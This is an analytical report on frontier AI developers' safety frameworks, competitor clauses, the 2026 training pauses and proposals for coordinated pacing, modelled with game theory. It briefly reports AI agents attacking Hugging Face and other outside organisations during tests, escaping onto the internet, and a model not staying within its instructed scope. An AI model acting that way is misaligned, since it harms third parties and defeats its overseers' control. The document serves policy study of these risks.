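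Critics also complained that Anthropic blamed the lack of regulation but didn't campaign hard enough for regulation. Williams and Freund wrote in early 2026 that the company's efforts seemed to fall short of what its own argument required. The complaint has been weaker since November, when Amodei proposed legislation that included speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable.

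### What Anthropic now promises about its rivals

Appendix A of Anthropic's current policy describes three situations in which its duties depend on its competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic has to establish | What it then has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has a "highly capable" model or will imminently develop one, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will. | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it still believes it has a significant lead. |
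| Competitors have strong safety measures | It has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, now or soon, can make such an argument. | Match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay as needed until it does. |
| General upleveling | It has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying. |

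A highly capable model is one past the threshold for automated research and development. Anthropic declared this threshold met in November 2026, so the first two situations are no longer purely hypothetical.

Anthropic's duty to delay when it is in the lead is unlikely to apply often. The leading American developers are usually only months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that nobody else is close. The duty also ends if a rival catches up during the delay, even if the safety work is unfinished.

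Anthropic's duty to match careful competitors applies only if it has strong evidence about all of them. If there were four competitors, and Anthropic had an independent 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each, it would have that evidence about all four only 41% of the time. A single competitor that published nothing could prevent the duty from ever applying.

Appendix A does not require any delay in the situation Anthropic says it expects, in which several developers have highly capable models and at least one is careless. Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the appendix doesn't cover, but this is a stated intention rather than a requirement. Such intentions still matter, and in November the company postponed its next pretraining run in what Amodei described as a voluntary step.

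The policy imposes extra procedures if Anthropic finds that industry-wide risk from AI is high and relies on marginal risk to justify continuing. Anthropic must then compare its abilities and safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of going ahead, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the marginal-risk argument plays a major role, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, must approve the risk report. These rules would make a decision to continue more visible and somewhat harder to make, but they do not forbid it.

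Karnofsky sees Appendix A as a signal of intentions more than a solution to the coordination problem. He argues that a stricter rule, such as pausing unless competitors prove they are careful, could force Anthropic into a damaging pause that nobody thought was a good idea. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start with strict requirements that it could relax if its competitors were careless, but now starts with weaker ones that it tightens if its competitors are careful or it has a clear lead. The old rule required Anthropic to keep its safeguards when it did not know what its competitors were doing, while the new one allows it to continue.

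### How competitor clauses can release everyone

In April 2025, OpenAI introduced a clause covering the release of a high-risk system by another developer without comparable safeguards. In that case, "we may adjust our requirements", OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The company would first have to confirm rigorously that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

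Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 is less specific. In it, the company presents some of the safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warns that its own adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Outsiders therefore have little way to tell when Google DeepMind would consider itself released from its commitments.

OpenAI also decides for itself whether its conditions are met. Its leadership can approve or reject safety recommendations, overseen by a board committee, according to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. The clause may change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the whole framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for stronger safeguards. One is the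 breach, in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, and the other is preliminary evidence that Astra might be at the Critical level for cyberattacks.

A conditional promise is easier to make than an unconditional one, because the developer doesn't have to stop while its rivals continue. Suppose that A and B each promise to stop if the other does, with a penalty of 60 for continuing when the other has stopped. If B stops, A gets −10 by continuing and 0 by stopping, so it stops. If B continues, A owes no penalty and gets −10 by continuing and −30 by stopping, so it continues. The promises turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

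Both developers stopping is now an equilibrium, but so is both continuing, in which case neither has broken its word. A should stop only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to stop. A larger penalty would lower that figure, to one in five if the penalty were 130.

When there are several developers, one careless company can give all the others grounds to relax their safeguards. Suppose a company with no safety framework releases an unprotected model, which adds 4 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. Four other developers then invoke their competitor clauses and relax their safeguards, each adding 1 point. Each might argue that a single point is not a meaningful increase, but together they have doubled the added risk. OpenAI's rule requires its safeguards to stay more protective than the other developer's, but this sets a low minimum if the other developer's safeguards are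 very weak.

A clause that lets a developer relax its safeguards based on a forecast can take effect even if nobody has been careless. Anthropic's 2024 wording required only that a competitor be about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Two developers with that clause could each relax their safeguards because they expected the other to, making both forecasts come true. OpenAI's clause avoids this problem because it requires an actual release. It also requires a public acknowledgement, which gives others a chance to dispute the company's reasons, though perhaps only after it has relaxed its safeguards.

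### How companies have kept other public pledges

In 2023, the White House persuaded leading AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, including on security testing, protecting model weights and reporting what their systems can do. Sixteen companies eventually signed up. Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen against a detailed rubric in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), giving credit only for conduct the companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

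Some of those companies may have good security that they prefer not to describe, so the study probably understates what they do. But the public can't hold a company to a promise without being able to see whether the company is keeping it. The White House commitments also demanded fairly little of companies and did not require anyone to pause, so even a high score is weak evidence of how a company would treat a more demanding promise.

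The commitments that companies made in Seoul in May 2024 were more demanding. The signatories, eventually twenty of them, agreed to publish safety frameworks before the Paris AI summit in February 2025. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Anthropic signed, and its later decision to drop its own pledge to pause is hard to reconcile with that commitment.

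Williams and Freund count twelve companies that had published safety frameworks by early 2026. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 52%. They also found that nearly all the frameworks lacked capability thresholds at which the company would pause development.

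These grades measure the quality of the written frameworks, so a company's score may not reflect how careful it is or whether it follows its own rules. Anthropic has promised a third-party review about once a year, but the review covers only whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether those procedures led to good decisions.

One alleged breach of the Seoul commitments shows how small the penalty can be. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published its safety documentation only weeks later. In August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its pledge. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments, and it went on releasing new models.

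### What the commitments achieved

The clearest success is Anthropic's protection against misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons. Classifiers to block such misuse were in place when the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks without something very much like the Responsible Scaling Policy. People across the company had to build the classifiers into its products, keep them cheap to run, deal with customers whose harmless requests they blocked, and make sure partners selling Claude used them too. Many of these people had other priorities, and the policy gave them a common deadline and a reason to cooperate.

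Karnofsky is less sure that the result was worth the effort. Anthropic also met its security standard partly by narrowing it eight days before activating the protections, and the classifiers later turned out to have an eleven-month gap. Still, because of the promise, the company built safeguards that it might otherwise have postponed, and it reports that the burden on its operations was reasonable. A modest penalty can be enough to make a company keep such a promise, but the penalty would have to be very large to make it keep a promise to pause for years.

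Public reporting also put some pressure on Anthropic. Karnofsky has seen staff object to weakening a safeguard because the company would have to explain the change in its next report. The policy may also have influenced competitors and lawmakers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the European Union later required developers to have them. Governments were already pressing companies on safety at the time, so it is hard to tell how much of this Anthropic's example caused.

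OpenAI has also accepted some costly safeguards. Constantin reports that the monitoring OpenAI introduced in 2026 adds about 20% to its computing costs, and the company acknowledges that its safety requirements slow the release of new models. But these measures came after the Hugging Face breach, so OpenAI may have been responding to the incident more than keeping an earlier promise.

Anthropic has dropped most of its former conditions for continuing development and replaced them with public goals that it considers ambitious but achievable. Karnofsky expects these goals to work better than requirements nobody can meet. Mowshowitz doubts that a company will invest enough in safety if missing a goal no longer forces it to stop.

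One early result slightly supports Karnofsky's view. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined, and said it was only moderately confident of succeeding by January 2027. Anthropic says an automated system met the goal in October, based on a comparison with bounties the company ran on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September. But Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself, and meeting the goal did not require the company to delay a model.

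## What a pause or delay tells rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed part of their work in the second half of 2026 and said so publicly. Their rivals then had to decide whether the news changed anything for them. A pause can persuade a rival that it is safe to slow down too, or that it has a chance to get ahead. The rival learns nothing, though, if a developer determined to race would have made the same announcement.

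### Announcements that cost nothing

Economists call a message *cheap talk* if the sender loses nothing by sending it and nobody can check it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can convey more when the two sides' interests are closer.

Suppose a developer knows how dangerous its latest model is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and describes the danger to a rival building a similar one. The rival wants its caution to match the true danger. The developer wants the rival to be 0.1 more cautious than that, because a slower rival is good for business. The developer would inflate exact figures if the rival believed them, so it can credibly send at most two messages, "low danger" for anything below 0.3 and "high danger" for anything above it. The rival responds to "low" with a caution of 0.15 and to "high" with 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. A developer whose model is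 exactly at 0.3 would like a caution of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by misreporting. If the developer wanted 0.25 or more in extra caution, the rival could learn nothing from its messages.

Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that a promise to cooperate can be uninformative even when both sides would like to cooperate. In the earlier race between A and B, suppose that a catastrophe would lower each developer's payoff by 1,350, which makes the race an assurance game. If A plans to continue, it gets −78 when B also continues and −1 when B stops. A therefore wants B to stop whether or not A plans to stop, and will say "we are going to stop" in either case, so B learns nothing from the statement.

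### Signals that cost something

A *costly signal* is an action that reveals a party's intentions because a party with other intentions would not find it worthwhile. Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market shows why the action has to be harder for some parties than for others. In his model, a qualification can show employers which workers are productive, even if workers learn nothing by earning it, as long as productive workers can earn it more easily.

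A delay in training can work the same way. Suppose any developer that delays for six weeks loses sales and position worth 20. A careful developer values the resulting safer model at 12, so its net loss is 8. A developer that only wants to win places no value on the added safety and loses the full 20. If a reputation for caution is worth 15, only the careful developer delays, so rivals can tell which kind it is. If the reputation is worth 25, both delay and rivals learn nothing. The signal also fails if the developer that only wants to win loses less from the delay than it appears to, perhaps because its new chips were late anyway.

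In 1997, James Fearon distinguished two ways leaders can try to convince other states that they would fight. They can *sink costs*, for example by mobilising troops, spending money they can't recover whatever happens next. Or they can *tie their hands* with a public threat that voters would punish them for abandoning, which does them little harm if they follow through. In his model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this brings a greater risk of war.

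A developer that pauses training for six weeks cannot recover that time, and afterward it has much the same reasons to continue as before. The pause therefore shows rivals how much the developer was willing to give up, but does not change its future incentives. A pledge with a penalty attached does change those incentives, but penalties for breaking safety pledges have so far been small.

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied these ideas to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023) and added two kinds of signal. With instalment costs, the sender keeps paying over time, as it would if it agreed to lasting checks on its chip use. With reducible costs, it pays at the start but can recover the money later through its own behaviour, for example by investing in models that are easier to interpret.

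"Decoding Intentions," a 2023 paper co-written by Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, argues that Anthropic made its commitment to safety more credible by giving up revenue when it chose not to release the first version of Claude, finished in spring 2022. The paper considers OpenAI's detailed safety documentation for GPT-4 a less effective signal, because the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. But Anthropic's delay could not have encouraged rivals to hold back at the time, because they didn't know about it. Anthropic explained the decision publicly only in March 2023, after ChatGPT had set off a rush of releases.

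### How restraint can reassure a rival or encourage it

In the assurance game above, B should stop if it thinks A is more than three-quarters likely to stop. Suppose B initially thinks A is equally likely to be a careful developer, which will stop, or a determined one, which won't. A then announces a delay. If a careful developer would do this 90% of the time and a determined one only 20% of the time, B should now think A is 82% likely to be careful, so B stops. But if a determined developer would delay half the time, the figure rises only to 64%, so B continues.

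The same news has the opposite effect in a prisoner's dilemma. When each developer would lose 500 in a catastrophe, B gains 20 by continuing if A continues, and 50 if A stops. If A convinces B that it will stop, B therefore has more reason to continue, because B can then take the prize.

In the earlier war of attrition between Ann and Ben, Ann gains by staying another month only if Ben is more than 10% likely to leave in that month. If Ben pauses and she takes this as a sign of weakness, she might raise her estimate to 15%. Her expected gain from another month is then 15 and the cost is 10, so she stays.

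A delayed release can reassure rivals because, in a pre-emption game, a developer that credibly puts off its launch gives the others time to finish testing. Shelving a release could therefore calm rivals even if stopping training would encourage them to keep investing.

### When openness makes a race more dangerous

Announcing a pause often reveals something about a developer's capability as well as its intentions. Emery, Park and Trager's *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a preliminary draft of their later article on technology races, models what happens when rivals learn about each other's capabilities. It compares the same three situations as Armstrong and colleagues, in which players know no capabilities, only their own, or everyone's.

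As in that earlier model, performance is capability minus safety, and the risk of disaster is one minus the winner's safety. But here the better performer doesn't always win. If the two performances are k₁ and k₂, player 1 wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂))),

where e is the usual mathematical constant and m measures how *decisive* the race is. When m is zero, the outcome is a coin toss. When m is very large, the slightest lead wins.

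When two players know they are equally capable and neither values the other's success, a small increase in one player's safety, ds, raises the value of winning by ds. The player wins half the time, so it gains ds/2. The increase also lowers its chance of winning by m·ds/4, which is a loss of s·m·ds/4 because a win is worth s, the player's current safety level. The gain equals the loss when s = 2/m. If m is 10, each player chooses a safety level of only 0.2, so the risk of disaster is 80%.

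If the developers know instead that one of them is a full unit of capability ahead, the leader can be careful and still usually win. When m is 10, the same reasoning gives a safety level of about 0.90 for the leader and 0.11 for the laggard, and the leader wins 89% of the time.

| | m = 10 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a performance lead of 0.1 wins the race | 73% | 60% |
| Risk of disaster when both know they are level | 80% | 50% |
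| Risk of disaster when both know that one is a full unit ahead | 18% | 15% |

Openness therefore makes some races safer and others more dangerous, depending on what it reveals. In one of the simulations by Emery and colleagues, players who know both capabilities run a higher risk on average than players who know only their own, but only when m is above about 6. In less decisive races, players who learn that their capabilities are far apart quickly become more careful. Players who know only their own capability don't learn that one of them has almost no chance of winning, so they keep taking risks. Knowing neither capability is again at least as safe as knowing one or both, although real developers always have some idea of their own capabilities.

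The danger also grows if the loser's technology can cause a disaster too, because the loser is usually less capable and tends to have cut more corners. Each player also has less reason to take care when part of the result depends on the other. When nobody knows any capabilities and enmity is at its highest, each player halves its safety level if the winner's safety counts for only half of the total, unless both were already at the maximum.

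It is unclear how decisive the AI race is. Emery and colleagues suggest that it would be decisive if progress came mainly from adding computing power to known methods, and less so if researchers were unsure which algorithms would work. Frontier developers rely on both added computing power and uncertain research into algorithms. The American developers also already know that they are close, so one more disclosure may not change much. The model covers information about capability, not what a developer reveals by explaining how its safeguards work or why it has stopped.

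### The pauses and delays of 2026

The steps that OpenAI and Anthropic took differed considerably in scope.

| Step | What stopped | What went on | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, and its largest planned run | Smaller training runs, other research, products | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | Security tests in which AI agents tried to escape | Eleven days |
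| OpenAI, September | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Not disclosed | No end date |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model, and general release of new frontier models | Existing models, safety work | At least six weeks for pretraining |
| Anthropic, November | Use of each newly trained frontier model in research on making future models more capable | Alignment, security and safety research | Fourteen days per model |

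OpenAI's August pause followed the Hugging Face breach in July and the first signs that Astra might be at the Critical level. Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. On 7 August it announced its concern about Astra, which had taken no part in the attack. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

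OpenAI described the two-week training pause in the past tense on 18 August. It wrote that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", and that a significant number of jobs involving Astra were still waiting to move to more secure systems. But it stressed in its policy newsletter that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". It restarted its largest run on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*.

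Fortune (2026) reported on 8 September that in mid-August, OpenAI's number of experiments per researcher reached its highest level since the company began counting in January 2025. A rival would therefore have been wrong to think OpenAI had gone idle. The record doesn't prove that the pause had no effect, though, because more small experiments could have filled the time that the large runs left free.

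The September pause was broader but shorter. It ended on 1 October, but OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks, a rival that relied on public statements would have thought OpenAI was still paused. If OpenAI hoped that others would slow down too, the pause ended before they could have done much.

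On 28 September, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its instructions allowed. Of OpenAI's steps, this is perhaps the closest to what a safety threshold is meant to do, since a finding about a model kept it from the public. However, the test was not one of the company's published capability thresholds.

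Rivals can infer less about OpenAI's intentions from its two training pauses than the cost of those pauses might suggest. OpenAI paused after its own agents had attacked another company or escaped onto the internet, and even a developer that cared nothing about catastrophe would have had to respond, if only to limit its legal exposure. The same is true of Anthropic's earlier pauses in some higher-risk training, which lasted several weeks in the summer and came after its models had breached three outside organisations. Fortune (2026) adds that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work from April and cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters. Outside safety experts welcomed the measures at both companies, though some said more was needed.

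Anthropic's November delay may be more informative because, unlike the pledge to pause that the company dropped in February, it didn't depend on first finding that a model was too dangerous. Amodei said Anthropic would postpone pretraining further if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to safety projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). A company only pretending to slow down would probably not want to take so many people off that work.

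The delay is almost entirely a sunk cost in Fearon's sense. Anthropic bears that cost between November and January, and faces no set penalty if it then starts pretraining with the work unfinished. The fourteen-day wait is closer to an instalment cost, because Anthropic waits again each time it trains a model that advances the frontier. But Amodei calls the wait an experiment, so the company could drop it at any time.

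### Whether outsiders can see a delay

Outsiders can't check the original November date for Anthropic's pretraining, and Tech Trenches adds that they won't see when it begins either. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security and alignment work is good enough. Outsiders can't measure OpenAI's delay of Astra either, because the company had never published a release date. It began rolling the model out on 3 September, less than four weeks after the announcement.

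A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, raises a similar doubt. The commenter asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a set of models and would have spent the next six weeks on later stages of training anyway. This is plausible, because Anthropic had completed three unreleased models between July and October. If so, Anthropic gave up little by pausing.

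The best evidence that Anthropic really did delay a training run is in its prospectus. Tech Trenches reports that the filing of 26 October said the company had "recently" decided to delay the pretraining of a new frontier model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. Tech Trenches accepts that the delay is genuine because Anthropic could face legal action over a false statement in a prospectus. The filing also shows that Anthropic made the decision at least five weeks before Amodei's essay. It doesn't confirm the original start date, or that the company would have been ready to start then.

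Other readers of the LessWrong post doubt that Anthropic would fake a pause. Some argue that an employee would expose it. This is somewhat plausible, because many people at Anthropic would know the training schedule and staff can report violations anonymously. But a manager can move a date for several reasons at once, and an employee who saw only part of the plan might have nothing clear to report. Another argument is that Anthropic would lose valuable trust for a small gain, unless it thought it was within months of superintelligence. If so, outsiders should trust an announced pause least when Anthropic might be that close.

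The fourteen-day wait is even harder to check. Anthropic has to decide whether an experiment is safety research, which is exempt, or research into making models more capable, and the same experiment can be both. Tech Trenches complains that Amodei's essay mentions no log of which jobs used the new model. Evaluators with access like an employee's could help with both problems, and Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with some.

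Critics also point to the share price. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, the day of the essay, to close at $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches concludes that investors did not see the six-week delay as harmful to the company. It concedes that index funds may have caused the rise, because the index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close and funds that track those indexes had to buy it.

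Another reason the rise is weak evidence is that investors had been able to read about the delay in the prospectus for five weeks, so any loss they expected from it should already have been in the share price. But if announcing a delay did push up a company's shares, rivals could not use the announcement to tell a careful developer from a determined one, because both would have equally good reason to make it.

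### What rivals did next

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted the two companies in August. Meta released an open model, Muse Glimmer, on 10 August, according to Hindustan Times. That was three days after OpenAI's announcement about Astra but eight days before OpenAI disclosed its training pause, so the release can't have been a response to the pause. In September, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed another Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported, but he still implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

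Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of a news article hostile to Amodei's proposals. Google says the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on a leading index of coding agents. All four came out before Amodei's essay. The first came out after OpenAI's September pause had ended but before OpenAI said it had ended.

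Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into a pause that OpenAI had not yet announced. The timing doesn't show that Anthropic was taking advantage of the pause, because a company can't prepare a frontier model in two days and there is no sign that Anthropic knew OpenAI had paused.

No matching pause by xAI or a Chinese developer is publicly known. According to ANI, Musk replied "Dario is right" to Amodei's first essay in September, but without a change at xAI, his reply commits the company to nothing.

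None of these sequences shows that a pause caused what followed. Companies set their release dates long in advance, and frontier models appear so often that almost any pause will overlap with a rival's launch. If the other developers together release one model every two weeks on average, at random times, at least one release will fall within 54% of eleven-day pauses and 95% of six-week pauses, even if every rival ignores the pause.

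Evidence that restraint spreads calls for the same caution. Within weeks of OpenAI's September pause, and some time before 26 October, Anthropic decided to delay its pretraining. OpenAI had lost about 25 days of some of its most important training across its two pauses, which gave Anthropic room to lose some time too. One reader of the LessWrong post gives this as part of the explanation for the delay, along with a belief that Chinese developers were falling behind as distillation became harder. That would fit an assurance game, in which each side slows down once the other has. But both companies had seen their own models break into outside systems that summer, so each could have become more cautious regardless of what the other did. Amodei gave protecting the weights and the quality of alignment as his reasons, and did not cite OpenAI's pause as one.

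OpenAI published an essay on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's. It proposed limits on how far superintelligent systems should exceed human abilities and asked for common standards so that companies that take longer to test their systems don't lose out, according to Business Standard. The essay announced no new pause. OpenAI's request suggests it expects rivals to take advantage of restraint more than copy it, although a company that wanted to slow its rivals down would make the same request.

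### Announcements meant to make rivals give up

Developers also send signals that could discourage rivals from staying in the race. Avinash Dixit showed in 1980 that a company can deter a competitor by building capacity in advance. This works only if the spending changes what the company would do if the competitor entered the market. Capacity has this effect because, once the company has paid for it, competing aggressively is cheaper.

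Long contracts for computing power can have this effect. In the war of attrition, suppose Ann signs a contract that commits her to paying 8 of her 10 a month whether she stays or leaves. Leaving now saves her only 2 a month, so staying is better for her if Ben is more than 2% likely to leave in the coming month. If Ben can see the contract, he should expect a long wait and might leave at once. But if he has signed one too, each has a strong reason to wait for the other to leave.

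Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are much stronger signals than plans a company can still cancel, because such plans cost nothing to abandon. But the law required Anthropic to tell investors what it owed, and developers need the computing power in any case, so we can't assume that developers sign long contracts mainly to frighten each other.

Announcements about capability are harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the post of 7 August, reported "significant advancements in agentic coding and cybersecurity" while raising the alarm. A rival could read it as a warning to be careful, or as news that OpenAI was ahead. OpenAI had reason not to exaggerate, since the claim brought stricter safeguards and a delay, and customers would eventually try the model. Other claims are easier to make. Logan Kilpatrick of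 Google said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", according to Freedom Bunker, and outsiders had little way to test that.

How a rival responds to news of a pause or delay depends on how far behind it thinks it is. If it thinks it is close, it may cut corners instead of giving up. A developer that wants its rivals to quit therefore has a reason to overstate its lead, and rivals that understand this will discount its claims.

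No frontier developer is known to have left the race because of a rival's announcement. SpaceXAI has come closest to stepping back, by renting chips to Anthropic, but it still competes, and the income is a sufficient reason for a company to rent out spare chips.

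## Agreements between rivals and rules set by law

A developer that would lose by stopping alone can offer to stop if its rivals do too. Several proposals made in 2026 would turn that offer into an agreement between companies or a law that binds them all. Either way, each developer needs to know whether the others have stopped, and cheating has to leave a developer worse off than complying.

### What a conditional promise changes

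In the earlier race between A and B, where each developer would lose 500 in a catastrophe, A gets −10 if both continue and −30 if it stops alone, so it continues. Under an agreement that each will stop only if the other does, A can sign and get 0, or refuse and get −10. Both developers should therefore sign.

The difficulty comes after they sign, because A would get 50 by secretly continuing while B has stopped. Suppose B discovers this with probability d and starts racing again, which returns both to −10. A's expected payoff from cheating is then

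50(1 − d) − 10d = 50 − 60d,

which is negative only if d is above five-sixths, or about 83%. A fine makes up for weaker detection. If B would discover only half of all cheating, a fine of more than 40 for each discovered breach is enough to deter A.

B also has to detect cheating early. If both race and A wins with probability w, A's expected payoff is 100w − 60. Once a secret head start has raised w above 60%, A gains from cheating even if it is certain to be caught. Frontier developers are often only months apart, so an annual inspection would probably come too late.

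If each developer would lose 1,400 in a catastrophe, the race is an assurance game, and neither needs the threat of a fine to keep an agreement to stop. If B stops, A gets 0 by stopping too and −4 by cheating. But A gets −84 if it stops and B does not, so it still needs good evidence that B has stopped.

People close to the industry disagree about whether it is in a prisoner's dilemma. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who thinks the leading US companies are in one. Hammond wants an industry body that could verify safety practices and enforce coordinated delays. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving replies that the situation is too dangerous for anyone at a frontier laboratory to work on capabilities, and that if one laboratory stops, it becomes easier for others to follow. If Irving is right, developers need to see others stop more than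 they need enforcement.

### Embedded evaluators and the White House Accord

In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed an open letter known as "Pacing the Frontier". They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The letter asked for government support for an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development (quoted in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*). The signatories wanted to be able to slow down later, but did not call for an immediate pause.

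In September, Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Second, democratic governments and the industry would govern the pace of AI together. Third, the United States would seek safety coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Altman also supported giving evaluators access, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*.

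Embedded evaluators could detect breaches of a conditional promise, but this would help only if rivals hear what they find. An evaluator inside A could tell B only whether A had kept the agreement. That would reassure B without revealing how capable A's AI systems are, which matters because in some of the race models above, the race becomes more dangerous when rivals learn that they are level. The evaluator would also need a firm right to report a breach, since Anthropic's redactions limited how much of its evidence METR could publish.

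On 29 September, President Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a signatory would not break any law by ignoring its auditor.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei went further in November and asked for legislation. His five principles would apply only to frontier companies, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

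- *Risk assessments.* A company would assess a new frontier model when it starts training it and when it starts using it internally, as well as before release. It would also have to disclose serious incidents.
- *Testing and audits.* Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security.
- *Embedded evaluators.* Every frontier company would have to accept them, in an arrangement similar to bank supervision.
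- *A speed limit.* A company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. An agency could extend the wait, and safety research would be exempt.
- *Pacing.* A qualified agency would set capability thresholds, and the government could block models that crossed them without matching improvements in safety and security. Amodei did not suggest any values for the thresholds.

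Under the second principle, regulators could also stop a company from training a model or using it internally if the risk to the public was unacceptable, but they would have to follow a clear procedure, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). This power would matter most for automated research, where the danger arises before any customer sees the model.

The speed limit has every developer wait equally long, so none falls behind by waiting, whereas a developer that waited 90 days alone could lose most of its lead. The wait also slows developers more when progress is faster. Suppose a developer trains a new generation every 180 days and does nothing while it waits. A 75-day wait lengthens the cycle by 42%, to 255 days. If AI has shortened the cycle to 30 days, the same wait makes it three and a half times as long, or 105 days. Real developers would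 keep working with their older models, so they would lose less time.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic's fourteen-day version would postpone the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if the company kept it up throughout. The six-week delay in pretraining would add only two or three days of delay, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

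These are the middle values of very wide ranges, and the estimate of the longer wait assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's rule would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A developer could try to avoid it by making many small improvements, so an agency would have to measure progress across a series of models.

Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. An inspector can count chips more easily than judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough. But Lifland also supports giving the government power to block models, because the alternative is to let companies weigh risks to the public against their own benefits.

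### OpenAI's proposed limits on superintelligence

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their proposal on the same day as Amodei's. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. These limits could rise as safety techniques and human capabilities improve. To pass each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. The first test would be whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

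They suggest using *perplexity*, alongside other evaluations, to decide when a model reaches a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure means better prediction. Suppose a model gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three words that came next in a document. The geometric mean of these probabilities is 1/4, so the perplexity is its inverse, 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words each time.

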